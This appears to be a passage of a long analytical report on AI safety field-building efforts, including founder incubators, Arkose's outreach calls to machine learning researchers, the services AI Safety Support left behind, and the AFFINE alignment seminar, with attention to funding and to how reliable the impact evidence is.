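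The first was funding. Snodin knew it had contracted after FTX's collapse, but funders set a higher bar than he expected, took longer to answer, and were more skeptical of incubation in particular. He also thought that creating organizations was less valuable when there was little money to keep them going, since a new project might only compete with existing ones for the same grants.

The shortage also kept the team from trying some of its plans, including hiring a founder in residence, an entrepreneur who would get a 12-month contract, study one area of existential risk, and then start a project in it. Manifund's *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team founder in residence hire* records the team's request for money. Austin Chen of Manifund liked the team's general approach but doubted that the model worked. He knew of no outstanding technology company that had begun that way, and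 a group of founders who had joined the startup incubator Y Combinator without ideas seemed to have done badly. Snodin answered that nonprofit work on existential risk might be different and that a trial would teach them more than further theorizing. In December he listed the model among the approaches that still looked promising.

The team still had money, however, and Snodin said it had certainly not tried every possible funder. It stopped because it expected fundraising to take a lot of time and produce little. Hepburn faced a tighter constraint at AI Safety Support, which could no longer pay anyone. Working inside an institute probably made it easier to stop early, since the staff could move to other projects before the money ran out.

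Snodin's second reason was that AI projects were hard for this team to incubate. Its members were generalists with one to five years of work on existential risk, and they knew less about AI than about ways to make civilization more resilient. Few of the AI projects involved a product that a founder could test with customers and quickly improve. Most needed someone who knew the field and its people, and who cared enough about extreme risks to notice when the project might be making them worse. The team had hoped to recruit experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, but such founders were poorly suited to these projects.

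Many of the ideas also did not need a new organization. A research agenda, for example, might need only an existing group willing to take it up. A commenter under Snodin's post agreed that larger think tanks could often start such projects more effectively, because they already had administrators, contacts and a reputation. This argument would have applied even if money had been easy to get.

The third reason was that the available founders were not as strong as the team had expected. Few candidates for the university project knew much about US policy careers, and sources such as 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, supplied fewer good leads than Snodin had hoped. He was especially unsure of this judgment because the team had run only one full search and could offer little financial security.

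He expected funding for AI projects to improve within one or two years and advised would-be incubators to spend that time founding something themselves. The forecast looks right for the field as a whole, since Open Philanthropy, now renamed, gave AI safety far more in 2025 than in 2023. Its staff may still have been just as skeptical of incubators, however.

### What became of the university project

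The two founders were Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena. According to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, Joseph had founded a university nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years. Saxena was a lawyer with a doctorate who had worked on climate and nuclear law and led legal work at a software startup. Both had entrepreneurial experience, but neither seems to have worked in AI policy before, which fits Snodin's account of the candidates. They had also never worked together.

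The founders had four to six months to design and run a pilot. Renan Araujo, a former member of the Existential Security Team, gave $25,000 through Manifund for venues, contractors and other expenses. Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 for the founders' salaries and support for up to four months, and was asking Open Philanthropy to fund six. Araujo thought his grant was urgent because other grantmakers could not decide before the January start. He disclosed as conflicts of interest that the idea came from his old team and that he would help oversee the project.

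The application included a "premortem", a list of ways the project might fail. The two founders might not work well together or might lose momentum while waiting for more money, and the pilot might have little effect or do harm. Rethink Priorities planned advice, early fundraising and regular oversight to reduce these risks.

No public account of the pilot seems to exist. Manifund still marks the grant as active and has no report of results. In late 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* named six projects that the institute had recently supported. The pilot was not among them, but the list was explicitly incomplete. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has a staff profile titled *Dr Aishwarya Saxena*. It shows that Saxena joined as a climate researcher in August 2023, before the university project began, and doesn't mention the project.

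The most likely explanation is that the project ended during or soon after the pilot. It may instead have continued under another name, or the founders may have run a useful event and decided against building an organization. A cheap pilot that leads people to stop is a reasonable outcome, but Araujo had justified the grant partly by what others could learn from it. Without published results, other incubators cannot learn much, because they do not know whether students came, whether any went into policy, or which of the risks in the premortem materialized.

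Rethink Priorities no longer lists anyone under the Existential Security Team, but the administrative service that had helped the team has outlasted it. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* reports that the service had supported 15 projects by the end of 2025. Its fees for new projects typically start at 14 percent, so it has an income that an incubator for unfunded founders lacks.

### Many ideas, few of them ready

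Both teams had long lists of ideas that were less useful than they looked. The ideas in the LE Project's matchmaking pilot had explanations of a sentence to a few paragraphs, and hardly anyone had examined them closely. The Existential Security Team put more work into its ideas but was willing to take only four of about 300 to founders. The entries in a list of titles are mostly problems that somebody thinks deserve attention. A founder also needs to know who would use the new organization, what it would do in its first months, why nobody is doing it already, and how it could cause harm.

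Experts told the LE Project that no idea was clearly the best, because an idea's value depended on who was available to carry it out. So an incubator that starts with people, as the fellowship did, may find that they spend most of their time looking for something to do, while one that starts with ideas may spend months on a plan that no suitable person wants. Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities, seems to handle this by selecting people first and then giving them ideas its staff have researched. The LE Project's founders also thought a fellowship with ideas checked in advance might work well, but the project closed before they could try it.

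Rethink Priorities had one earlier success with Condor Camp, a program that looks for people in Brazil who might work on existential risks. Araujo began it as a research project at the institute and ran the pilot himself. After a further year of experiments, Carmen Medina replaced him as director. She took over a program that had already been tried with participants, while Joseph and Saxena received a plan. This example supports the team's later interest in running projects internally before looking for someone else to lead them, though one case cannot show that this order is better.

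The shortage of founders is harder to measure than the shortage of finished ideas. The LE Project promoted its survey only moderately and thought it had missed many people. Its figure of fewer than 25 also depends on requiring experience in two unusual fields. A commenter on the project's results who had experience in both pointed out that longtermists and entrepreneurs are each a very small minority, so few people will be both even if the two interests tend to go together. An incubator that also requires a third kind of knowledge, such as how Congress works, has even fewer candidates.

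The number of founders an incubator attracts also depends on what it offers them. Rethink Priorities offered a stipend equivalent to $54,000 to $78,000 a year for full-time work, guaranteed for at most four months, and no help with a visa. Someone with several years in US policy would probably have had to leave a better-paid and much safer job. Snodin recognized that this might have kept experienced people away. The small number who were willing to apply on those terms therefore can't be used to estimate how many experienced people there were.

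In the matchmaking pilot, about a quarter of the people the LE Project approached applied to lead a project, which gives some reason for optimism here. They had not yet left a job or accepted a grant, so fewer would have been willing to become founders. Still, the result suggests that an incubator may do better by approaching particular people than by waiting for applications. Snodin listed this kind of intensive search among the methods his team had not tried.

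After the Existential Security Team's work ended, Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for gaps in AI safety, partly to find new projects to incubate. Dickens reviewed 34 areas and 77 organizations and found that advocacy and communication aimed at getting policies adopted were neglected. The Existential Security Team had chosen to run its own project in a similar area.

### How much experience and how much caution

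When the LE Project's founders published their findings, a forum user called An1lam objected that the findings would discourage people from trying. In the comment, which came out of a conversation with another writer, AppliedDivinityStudies, An1lam argued that the project had not been entrepreneurial enough. If there were already plenty of experienced longtermist founders, An1lam wrote, nobody would need an incubator to produce them. Nick Bostrom had not founded an institute before the Future of Humanity Institute, and the people behind the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism had lacked that sort of experience too.

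These examples show that founders can succeed without experience, but not how often they do, because the list leaves out organizations that failed early. Leung agreed in her reply that an incubator should create the experience people lack, but she said the team had only meant that few people were ready to start something substantial right away. That was why it recommended a community for founders and programs that would employ them while they learned.

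The harder disagreement was over how much harm longtermist projects could do. The LE Project's founders thought that the possible harm of such a project could equal or exceed the possible good. A badly run AI policy group, for example, might alienate officials and make them less willing to listen to the next one, whereas an investor in an ordinary startup can lose only the money invested. An1lam accepted that the risk was real but considered it exaggerated, and wanted funders to ask whether their projects would do more good than harm on average.

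Suppose a project has a 30 percent chance of doing 10 units of good, a 10 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 3 − 2 = 1, so a funder following An1lam's rule would support it. If the possible harm is 40 units, the expected value is −1 and the same funder should refuse. For a new kind of project, nobody can reliably tell which estimate of the harm is closer, so the rule alone is little help in deciding whether to fund it.

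Leung had started the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project partly because she worried that people were too cautious, and she did not want founders to avoid every project that could do harm. She wanted them to show that they had thought about the risks and had reasonable ways to reduce them. She would support a project whose expected value was still high, and thought most effective altruism funders would too. An1lam replied that the two of them agreed about much more than expected, though perhaps still not about harm.

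Another commenter, who had previously warned about accidental harm, mostly agreed with An1lam and cared more about being able to stop a harmful project than about preventing every mistake. Funders and advisers who work closely with a founder have more influence over whether the founder stops. In the example with 40 units of harm, a funder who could stop half of the harmful projects in time would raise the expected value from -1 to +1. The funder could do this only if the harm built up gradually and somebody noticed it.

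They also disagreed about Y Combinator, which many people suggested as a model. The LE Project's founders thought it unsuitable because there were only hundreds of potential longtermist founders and very few existing startups to choose from. An1lam replied that Y Combinator had also started with a smaller pool and helped enlarge it. Leung put more weight on how long it takes to get feedback. A software founder can release a product, see whether people use it and improve it within weeks, but an organization meant to reduce existential risk may not know for years whether it is succeeding. An1lam suspected the preference for research and strategy came partly from habit in a movement that liked talking more than doing. Leung said that the fellowship had taught ordinary startup methods and that some of its advisers were experienced entrepreneurs.

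Neither program really tested whether funders should back less experienced people more boldly. The fellowship's panel made small offers even though it had more than $300,000 available. One of the organizers explained that the panel had been unsure what the recipients of the two smaller offers would do, though one of those groups was offered more than it had asked for. Funders generally preferred to give founders they did not fully trust short grants with frequent checks, which limits the damage if a project goes wrong. But a three-month grant leaves most of the risk with the founder, and people with good jobs and long experience have the least reason to accept that.

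## The AI Safety Field Building Hub and Arkose: calls with machine learning researchers, 2022–2025

Both founder incubators had trouble finding people with enough experience. Thousands of people in machine learning already knew how to run experiments, publish papers and supervise students, but few of them worked on AI safety. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, founded two organizations to reach them. The AI Safety Field Building Hub started in July 2022 with money from the Future Fund and lasted six months. Its successor, Arkose, held calls with 311 researchers and engineers between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of funding.

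### Ninety-seven interviews and a six-month hub

In February and March 2022, before starting the Hub, Gates interviewed 97 researchers with recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Gates asked what they expected from AI, explained the alignment problem, and asked whether they might want to work on it. Only 41 percent had already heard of AI alignment.

The Hub was supposed to continue this work and help other field-builders. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022), Gates pointed out that people who wanted to try AI safety research could apply to several programs for a mentor, a project and pay, but people who wanted to try field-building had to find all three themselves. The Hub offered them $30 to $40 an hour to work on a project under Gates's guidance, initially for two months. Other organizations could submit projects they had no time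 for.

Most of Gates's own projects targeted established researchers, whom other field-builders had largely neglected. Gates thought these researchers were less willing than students to change careers, but that more would switch if the wider AI field respected safety research and rewarded it with publications and promotions. The announcement also warned that poor outreach could do more harm among researchers than among students.

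According to Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), the Hub released 72 more interview transcripts, bringing the total to 83, along with a statistical analysis and a website that answered common objections to AI safety arguments. It also paid people for small pieces of work, such as a list of alignment organizations and a summary of forecasts about advanced AI.

The Hub's most ambitious project was a five-hour survey in which participants read several texts on AI safety and responded to them critically. In the pilot, 28 researchers finished it. Eight seemed fairly or very interested in alignment afterward, and two seemed actively annoyed. Gates wanted a better ratio before sending the survey to more people. According to *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, the participants most liked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning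 professor, and tended to dislike the texts by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy. The exact ranking means little with only 28 readers, but it fits Gates's view that researchers need material written with them in mind.

Gates stopped hiring on 12 November 2022, two days after the Future Fund's team resigned, and closed the Hub in early February 2023 as the money ran out. Even with another grant, the Hub would probably not have continued as announced, because it had already failed at two of its main aims. Gates rarely liked other people's project ideas better than their own, and matched only one or two suggestions with someone ready to carry them out. Gates also found hiring, evaluating and training people stressful, and ended up working with a few near-equals and mentored no newcomers.

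Field-building could be draining too, and Gates had tried several ways of making it sustainable before FTX collapsed. By the end they had found a way of working they enjoyed, so exhaustion doesn't explain why the Hub closed when it did. Gates planned to take a break of two to five months and hoped to return with a smaller, more focused organization, probably called Arkose. They expected the decision to return to depend largely on how easy funding would be to get and how steady it would be.

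### From a list of authors to a call

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) funded Arkose. *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $683,000 for Arkose, over one and a half times the total of the three grants to AI Safety Support. Gates had expected to focus on surveys, which can reach many people cheaply, and found interviews tiring, but Arkose spent most of its effort on calls.

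Arkose began with a staff of three, Gates and two people in operations. In a Q&A accompanying its public launch, Arkose said it could offer calls only to professors, doctoral students, and industry researchers or engineers with experience in AI. By contrast, AI Safety Support had turned nobody away, and 80,000 Hours advised people on many kinds of careers. In mid-2024, Victoria Brook took over as executive director. Brook had studied medicine and neuroscience and, according to Brook's website, had organized research events and taught courses for several small AI safety organizations. Gates became president, an advisory role, and took a job at FAR AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs events for researchers.

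Arkose found most of the people it called by email. It kept a database of researchers who had papers accepted at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and picked out those it thought would benefit most from a call. Each week it invited 200 to 500 of them to book one. The emails were barely personalized, though academics, for example, got a different version from people in industry. About 2.3 percent of recipients responded.

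At that rate, a week's emails would bring 5 to 12 responses. But the emails led to only 179 calls in about 18 months, or two to three a week, so either Arkose did not always send that many emails, or many people who responded never had a call. The other 132 calls came from referrals and from people who applied on the website, including some who had come through SERI MATS (by then called MATS) or 80,000 Hours.

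The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and ranged from 10 to 79 minutes. The adviser adapted each call to how much the person already knew. On its fundraising page, Arkose estimated that 46 percent of the people it reached by email had known nothing about AI safety, and that another 25 percent had heard only vague arguments. With these people, the adviser first explained why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, then discussed safety research close to their own work and ways to get involved. People who already knew the field could get comments on their plans and suggestions of specific jobs, courses or grants.

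When someone asked about its pitch, Arkose said that talk of career coaching often did not suit academics, and that it helped to tell them AI safety was a serious field in which they could publish at top conferences and get grants. The adviser often told professors about funds that were open for applications. A professor can start a safety project without changing jobs, which is a much smaller step than the career change many newcomers have to make.

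After the call, Arkose could introduce the person to one of 41 AI safety experts if their research interests matched. It also offered to check on their progress if they set goals for what to do next, and 114 people, or 37 percent, did so. Only 4 percent had a second or third call. Most people therefore got one conversation of about half an hour, perhaps an introduction and a reminder, and the lists of papers and opportunities on Arkose's website.

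The calls reached few people far from the field's centers. Arkose had location data for 56 percent of the calls, and 90 percent of those were with people in the United States, Britain or the rest of Europe. The other 17 were with people in countries such as China, South Korea and Singapore. Arkose chose people based on their conference papers, so it mostly reached places that already had strong machine learning departments.

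### What 78 percent means

*Arkose is closing* reports that 78 percent of the professionals Arkose called said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. A footnote explains that this percentage includes only those who gave feedback immediately after the call, which 52 percent did. That is about 162 of the 311 people called. About 126 people, or 41 percent of everyone called, are therefore known to have said that the call accelerated their involvement.

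The true share depends on the 149 people who didn't answer.

| Assumption about the 149 who did not answer | People who would report a speed-up | Share of 311 |
|---|---|---|
| None would report one | 126 | 41% |
| Half as likely to report one as those who answered | 184 | 59% |
| Just as likely to report one | 243 | 78% |

People who enjoy a call are more likely to fill in a form about it, so the figure in the last row is probably too high. The figure in the first row is probably too low, because a busy professor may skip the form even after a useful conversation.

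Even with a full set of answers, the headline percentage would not show how much the calls had changed, because it counts someone who will start a week earlier the same as someone whose career has changed course. Arkose gave more detail in mid-2024, when it had held 161 calls and received 86 answers. Of those who answered, 53 expected the call to speed them up by at most three months, 12 expected three to twelve months, 3 reported a significant change of direction, and 18 reported no acceleration. If each person gained the midpoint of the range they chose, the 53 smaller gains would total about 80 months and the 12 larger ones 90 months. A handful of people may therefore account for most of what Arkose achieved, and a survey that misses half of the participants could easily miss some of them.

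Gates had wondered in 2022 whether researchers would respond as well to someone else. The survey suggests that Gates's successor could do the work, judging by researchers' first impressions. The mid-2024 figure was 79 percent, and the later answers work out at about 76 percent.

To say whether a call accelerated them, participants had to compare their plans with what they would have done without it. This was hardest for people who had only just heard of AI safety, for whom a call was most likely to make a large difference. They could hardly know when they would have come across the field again, or whether they would have cared. Participants from MATS could make a better guess, but a call was likely to make less difference to them because they would have had other people to ask for advice.

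Research on job training gives another reason for caution. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' opinions of an American training program with experimental estimates of its effects and found that the two were unrelated. Participants gave better ratings when they had received more help or were doing well afterward, whether or not the program was the reason. Arkose's participants answered before they had done anything as a result of the call, so they could judge only the conversation and their intentions.

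A follow-up to Gates's earlier interviews shows how far intentions and actions might differ. Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 (15 percent) said it had caused them to do anything new in their work. These answers are also self-reports, but nearly everyone Gates emailed replied, and they had time to act since the interviews. If Arkose's participants acted at the same rate, the 311 calls led about 45 people to do something new. The real number could well be higher, since Arkose's calls covered specific next steps and some participants had asked for a call.

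Arkose sent a similar form after six months and published the results in a chart. In the text, it said only that people had taken various concrete actions. When a reader asked about career changes and published research, Arkose replied that privacy concerns made it hard to share particular successes. Privacy is a good reason not to name a professor who is quietly changing fields, but a weaker reason not to state how many of the 311 had answered the form, started a safety project or applied for a grant.

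An experiment could have measured counterfactual impact better. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people who want to help animals, ran one experiment on its one-hour career calls and another on a nine-week course. It took the results as tentative evidence that both helped.

Arkose could have chosen at random which authors to email, but so few responded that the effect would have been hard to detect. If it had emailed 10,000 authors and left another 10,000 alone, about 230 would have responded. If a tenth of those had written a safety paper as a result, 23 more people would have written one. But if 5 percent of each group would have written one anyway, chance alone would produce a difference of 30 or more between the groups about a third of the time.

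A more practical trial would have randomly given half of the people who responded a call at once and the other half a call six months later. With 179 people, it would probably have detected a rise from 15 to 30 percent in the share who started something new, but usually not a rise from 15 to 20 percent. Some researchers would also have lost interest while they waited. It seems unreasonable to expect a team of three to have run such a trial from the start, but it might have been worth doing before Arkose asked funders to pay for hundreds more calls.

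### Close to the bar

By 2025 Arkose was running out of money. In a public appeal, *Arkose may be closing, but you can help*, it asked for at least $200,000, which would fund it for a year when added to its remaining money. It expected to hold 300 to 800 calls in that year. It had been holding about 200 a year, so even the lower figure meant 50% more calls with a team of the same size. One reader said they might pledge $8,000 if the total came close to the target.

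The price does not look unreasonable. If Arkose spent all of SFF's $683,000 on the 311 calls, the cost was about $2,200 per call and $5,400 per person known to have reported an acceleration. The true cost was probably somewhat lower, since the grant also paid for the website and Arkose still had some money left. Whether this was good value depends on what the calls led to. A few months of a professor's attention could easily be worth $5,400, particularly if students in the same laboratory took up the subject, but the money would have achieved little if the professor read two papers and went back to other work.

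Arkose applied to every major funder interested in AI safety field-building and to several smaller ones. In the appeal, it said several had told it that it was close to meeting their bar. After the closure, it said it had received very little feedback and often none. Both can be true, because an applicant who hears that it is close doesn't learn what to improve. Arkose at least got refusals, whereas AI Safety Support had run out of money while waiting for a decision.

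Arkose had little funding left and had heard no clear objection it could address, so it decided to close instead of making major changes to attract funders. This seems sensible, since RAISE's redesign after talking to a grantmaker had failed and Arkose had even less feedback to work from. Arkose's account of the closure doesn't mention exhaustion or a loss of faith in the work. It remained enthusiastic about this kind of outreach and offered to talk to anyone who wanted to try it.

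When a reader asked why such good survey results had not persuaded funders, Arkose suggested that they might worry that poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. It called this "just a guess" and expected several reasons. The worry is reasonable. Gates had raised it in 2022, and the pilot survey had annoyed two people out of 28, although it involved five hours of reading, which is more likely to annoy people than an email. The number of emails also matters. At a response rate of 2.3 percent, Arkose must have written to at least 7,800 people to arrange 179 calls. If it irritated one in a hundred, that would be about 78 people, roughly as many as the 73 email recipients who would have reported an acceleration if they answered like everyone else. However, most people forget an unwanted email within minutes, and nobody has shown that Arkose's emails made anyone less interested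 in AI safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz, one of twelve people who recommended grants in SFF's 2024 round, has given the closest thing to a funder's explanation. *The Big Nonprofits Post* calls Arkose a "highly plausible choice" for donors who want to fund this sort of work and praises its job board, but lists the confidence level of the assessment as "low". Mowshowitz was skeptical of giving priority to any program that brings new talent into AI safety, arguing that many good organizations already lacked money, so the field had a greater shortage of ways to use talented people than of talented people. Mowshowitz made an exception for leaders and managers, whom Arkose was not trying to recruit.

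This argument has some force against a program for students who will need jobs, but less against Arkose, because professors already have salaries and laboratories and can often pay for safety research with ordinary academic grants. Mowshowitz made much the same point in favor of another project, which paid legal scholars small stipends to work on AI risk.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) does not list Arkose among its grants, which totaled nearly $20 million. SFF's process generally favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so Arkose may have had such a recommender in 2023 but not in 2024. The same round gave MATS $639,000, so the recommenders as a group had not turned against training programs. But MATS could point to people who had finished months of supervised research, while Arkose's evidence was mainly opinions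 collected after a phone call.

Competition for grants had also increased. 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, written by another recommender in that round, estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, and that funding had not kept up with the field's growth. Open Philanthropy has not publicly explained its view of Arkose, but it does not seem to have doubted field-building in general. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a staff member after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving, argued that such work had had large and predictable effects on people now in the field. The argument rests partly on surveys of people who already work on AI risk. These surveys can identify what helped those people enter the field, but they leave out anyone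 who enjoyed a call and then took no further action.

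## What happened to the services and ideas after the closures

Nobody seems to have taken over Arkose's calls with machine learning researchers. In March 2026, AISafety.com's *Advisors* directory listed Arkose as inactive, and none of the active advisers specialized in people who already published in machine learning. The site's *Volunteer projects* list includes the idea of helping people move from making AI more capable to making it safe, which was marked "seeking owner" in 2026. Rethink Priorities had named a similar idea as one of its five favorites in 2023.

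The closest thing to a successor is a series of workshops for leading researchers held by FAR AI, the nonprofit Gates joined after running Arkose. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes an event on 6 July and names six earlier host cities, including Singapore. Arkose had held few calls in Asia, so the workshops may serve researchers there better. But they do little for the kind of person Arkose might have emailed, such as a doctoral student with one conference paper who has never heard of AI safety.

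Gates has since moved on to public campaigning. The organization Humans in Control says Gates founded it in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election and handed it over to Jon Warnow on 10 August.

### What remains of AI Safety Support

Most of AI Safety Support's (AISS's) services still exist in some form, but they no longer have a common home.

| Service | Who runs it or something similar now | Paid or volunteer | Condition |
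|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal sponsorship | Ashgro and several others | Paid | Growing through 2024 |
| Career calls | AI Safety Quest for anyone, other advisers for particular groups | Volunteers at AI Safety Quest | Active in March 2026 |
| AI Alignment Slack | No new owner announced | Unclear | Open in March 2026 |
| List of training programs | AISafety.com | 1.25 salaried staff and more than 30 volunteers | Active in September 2026 |
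| Lots of Links | Linda Linsefors | Apparently unpaid | Last updated in December 2024 |
| Matching with mentors | No direct successor | | Mostly available inside selective programs |

Fiscal sponsorship has done best. Hepburn runs Ashgro, the American charity he moved to when AISS paused. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, a sponsored project legally becomes part of Ashgro, which employs the project's leader. Ashgro handles the accounts, taxes and legal duties. A typical user might be an independent researcher with a grant or a new policy group of five people. Ashgro works with projects in most countries. American charity law bars it from supporting candidates for office and limits how much lobbying its projects can do.

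Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, a profile based on US tax filings, lists Ashgro's revenue as $75,000 in 2022, $2.1 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2024. Ashgro typically keeps 5 to 10 percent, and the rest presumably belongs to the projects it sponsors. At those rates, it would have kept $210,000 to $420,000 of its 2024 revenue for its own work. By comparison, AISS's three grants for its services totaled $425,000 over three years.

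The fee also leaves most of the grant applications to Ashgro's projects. Hepburn gave up AISS partly because he never wanted to be an applicant again. Ashgro still depends on the field's funders, but losing one project's grant costs it only a small part of its income. It can therefore advertise paid jobs, such as a remote operations post whose tasks included reviewing expenses and working out how to tax prize money. The 2024 filing lists Hepburn at 40 hours a week with no pay from the charity, so he may have had another source of income.

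Some of the projects Ashgro has sponsored also help newcomers. They include AISafety.info, a site that answers beginners' questions, and AI Safety Camp, which Hepburn and Linsefors had both helped organize before they founded AISS. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records a $200,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to the camp through Ashgro in 2025. A third project, the research group Timaeus, started with $143,000 in August 2023. It later merged with another organization, Resolution, and won $160 million, which Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calls Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Timaeus earned that grant with its research, but it would have had less time for research in its first years if it had needed to set up a charity.

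Small projects also no longer depend on a single fiscal sponsor. *Founder Toolkit*, another AISafety.com directory, lists several, and *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes the sponsorship that Convergence Analysis offers to a handful of outside teams.

Career calls have no comparable income, because the people who need them most can seldom pay. AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organization, has come closest to AISS's policy of helping anyone who asks. It offers one-to-one "navigation calls", events where people form teams to learn or work together, and online office hours. Its donation page showed $5,100 raised toward a $7,500 milestone, which would not pay one person for long. In March 2026 it was looking for a webmaster, a social media manager and someone to recruit more volunteers. It can't run out of salary money as AISS did, but the number of people it can advise depends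 on its volunteers' free time, and RAISE had found volunteers' time unreliable.

The other advisers mostly serve particular groups. In March 2026, *Advisors* listed 19 active services and three inactive ones. 80,000 Hours does not accept everyone who applies. Successif advises experienced professionals, and others specialize in British civil servants, management consultants, professionals in Germany or students choosing a thesis. An engineer with ten years of experience therefore has more advisers to choose from than in 2020. A beginner with an ordinary background can turn to AI Safety Quest, a few individuals, and general career services such as Probably Good.

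Part of an adviser's job has moved to websites. In a comment to the AISafety.com team, Lons wrote that AI Safety Quest's advisers shared that site more than any other resource, and that a guided tour of it could make up about a third of their calls. This fits Linsefors's recollection that many of the people AISS surveyed had asked for help that already existed. But some people don't know enough to use a directory. *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* describes an offer of calls to people who responded to the post. They were expected to be convinced about AI risk and to need a next step, but many needed an introduction to the whole field. About 11 of 27 calls had taken place, and another 12 people were waiting.

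AISS's list of training programs is in the best condition of its free resources. The list is now part of AISafety.com, whose team and volunteers planned to spend four days in September 2026 improving the site at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, where RAISE's team once lived. *AISafety.com hackathon 2026* describes this as a yearly event and offers participants free rooms and meals. SFF is still the only funder of the site's salaries, so if it refused a grant, the list could go back to being run by volunteers.

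The Lots of Links page is more out of date. Linsefors says she maintains it sporadically, asks for help and advises overwhelmed newcomers to contact AI Safety Quest. The December 2024 version still recommends Arkose to machine learning professionals. A dead link wastes only a minute of a reader's time, but a beginner can't easily tell which other entries are out of date.

The Slack still exists, although no successor has been publicly named for Hepburn, who had said that moderating it was not much of a burden. One volunteer project without an owner in March 2026 was a proposal to bring each year's PhD applicants together in a Slack or Discord group, which AISS had hoped its own Slack would do.

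### AFFINE and the search for new research directions

The AFFINE seminar pursued much of what Adam Shimi had wanted from Refine. Its organizers thought the field still lacked a good description of the alignment problem, and that most programs pushed newcomers toward smaller problems by expecting results within months. Thirty participants met in a chateau in the Czech countryside from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Because so many people had applied, Bagiński and Roberts opened an online version, which they announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*.

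The main organizer was Mateusz Bagiński, a researcher with a background in cognitive science. The mentors included Linsefors, a Refine participant, and Vanessa Kosoy, who had agreed to evaluate Refine's research. Two of the people now preparing the next seminar come from Orthogonal, the nonprofit Tamsin Leake founded after Refine.

Participants mostly taught each other. An app collected reading material and let them list topics they were willing to explain, so that others could book sessions with them. AFFINE said it relied on peer teaching because there were too few good mentors to assign one to everybody, and because having to explain an idea forces people to rethink it. Nineteen mentors gave talks, workshops and individual advice, some for only part of the month.

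AFFINE's organizers asked for no papers or other output, but many participants did not believe this and tried to work out what would impress them. According to a participant's comment under the retrospective, AFFINE held a mandatory meeting halfway through to tell everyone to stop focusing on presentable results. The organizers concluded that they should have said plainly from the start that participants were meant to think about the whole problem and attempt nothing that could be finished in a month.

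A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. Refine's participants had been just as pleased with their program, but the research directions they left with fell short. The AFFINE organizers did not expect to see any research directions from their seminar within a month.

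AFFINE clearly addressed one of Refine's faults. Refine's participants had only Shimi as a mentor, whereas AFFINE's could compare many views. But AFFINE's organizers still told participants that they were there for theory, not experiments, which is itself a strong view of the problem.

AFFINE's teaching only partly followed Shimi's conclusion that participants should understand the problem in detail before looking for ideas. The program devoted the whole month to understanding the problem, but its organizers admitted that their next curriculum should start more deliberately with the hard problems and the gaps in existing theories. They also planned to give each participant one mentor as a regular contact, which suggests that peer teaching had left some people without enough guidance.

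Recruitment had changed less. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, AFFINE's original proposal, required no knowledge of AI safety and listed mathematicians, philosophers and company founders among the people to recruit. But the organizers planned to find them through their own networks, with some paid recruiting, and most of the participants had a background in science, technology or mathematics. The linguists and sociologists who Shimi had said were missing were probably still absent. Several participants wanted to work in governance or public communication. The organizers first regarded this as a flaw, but changed their minds when these participants reported that the seminar had been more useful to them than governance events.

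PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) handles this problem better. Its three-month fellowship pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. It brings in more varied people than AFFINE but places each under an established researcher, which Shimi had wanted to avoid. Bagiński was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, and the organizers of the two programs have discussed working together. A joint program could recruit as widely as PIBBSS and give participants several mentors, but nobody has tried one yet.

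When AFFINE was raising money, Johannes C. Mayer, who later became one of the seminar's mentors, objected that neither peer teaching nor wider recruitment shows people how to do original research. In Mayer's experience, people who try to learn alignment research avoid the hard part by turning to something with a clear path, such as linear algebra or somebody else's papers. Mayer thought the proposal didn't describe the skills they needed, such as noticing their own confusion and continuing when there is no obvious next step, and so offered no way to teach them.

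Bagiński replied that he knew about these difficulties. He argued that people first had to learn which approaches had failed and why, and that those who did this best could develop the other skills over the following 11 months, in a fellowship for about ten of the participants. The seminar's private donor did not fund the fellowship, which was still only a plan after the seminar. AFFINE has therefore carried out only the stage it considered preparation, in a third of the time Refine had.

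The organizers budgeted $179,520 for the seminar, or about $6,000 for each of the 30 participants. They estimated that the seminar alone would achieve 44 percent of what they hoped for from the full $1.6 million program, and that adding a minimal fellowship for another $60,000 would raise this to 70 percent. One organizer, plex, later thought they had been too optimistic about what they could do with so little money. The organizers say they have not yet been able to do the more valuable half of the project.

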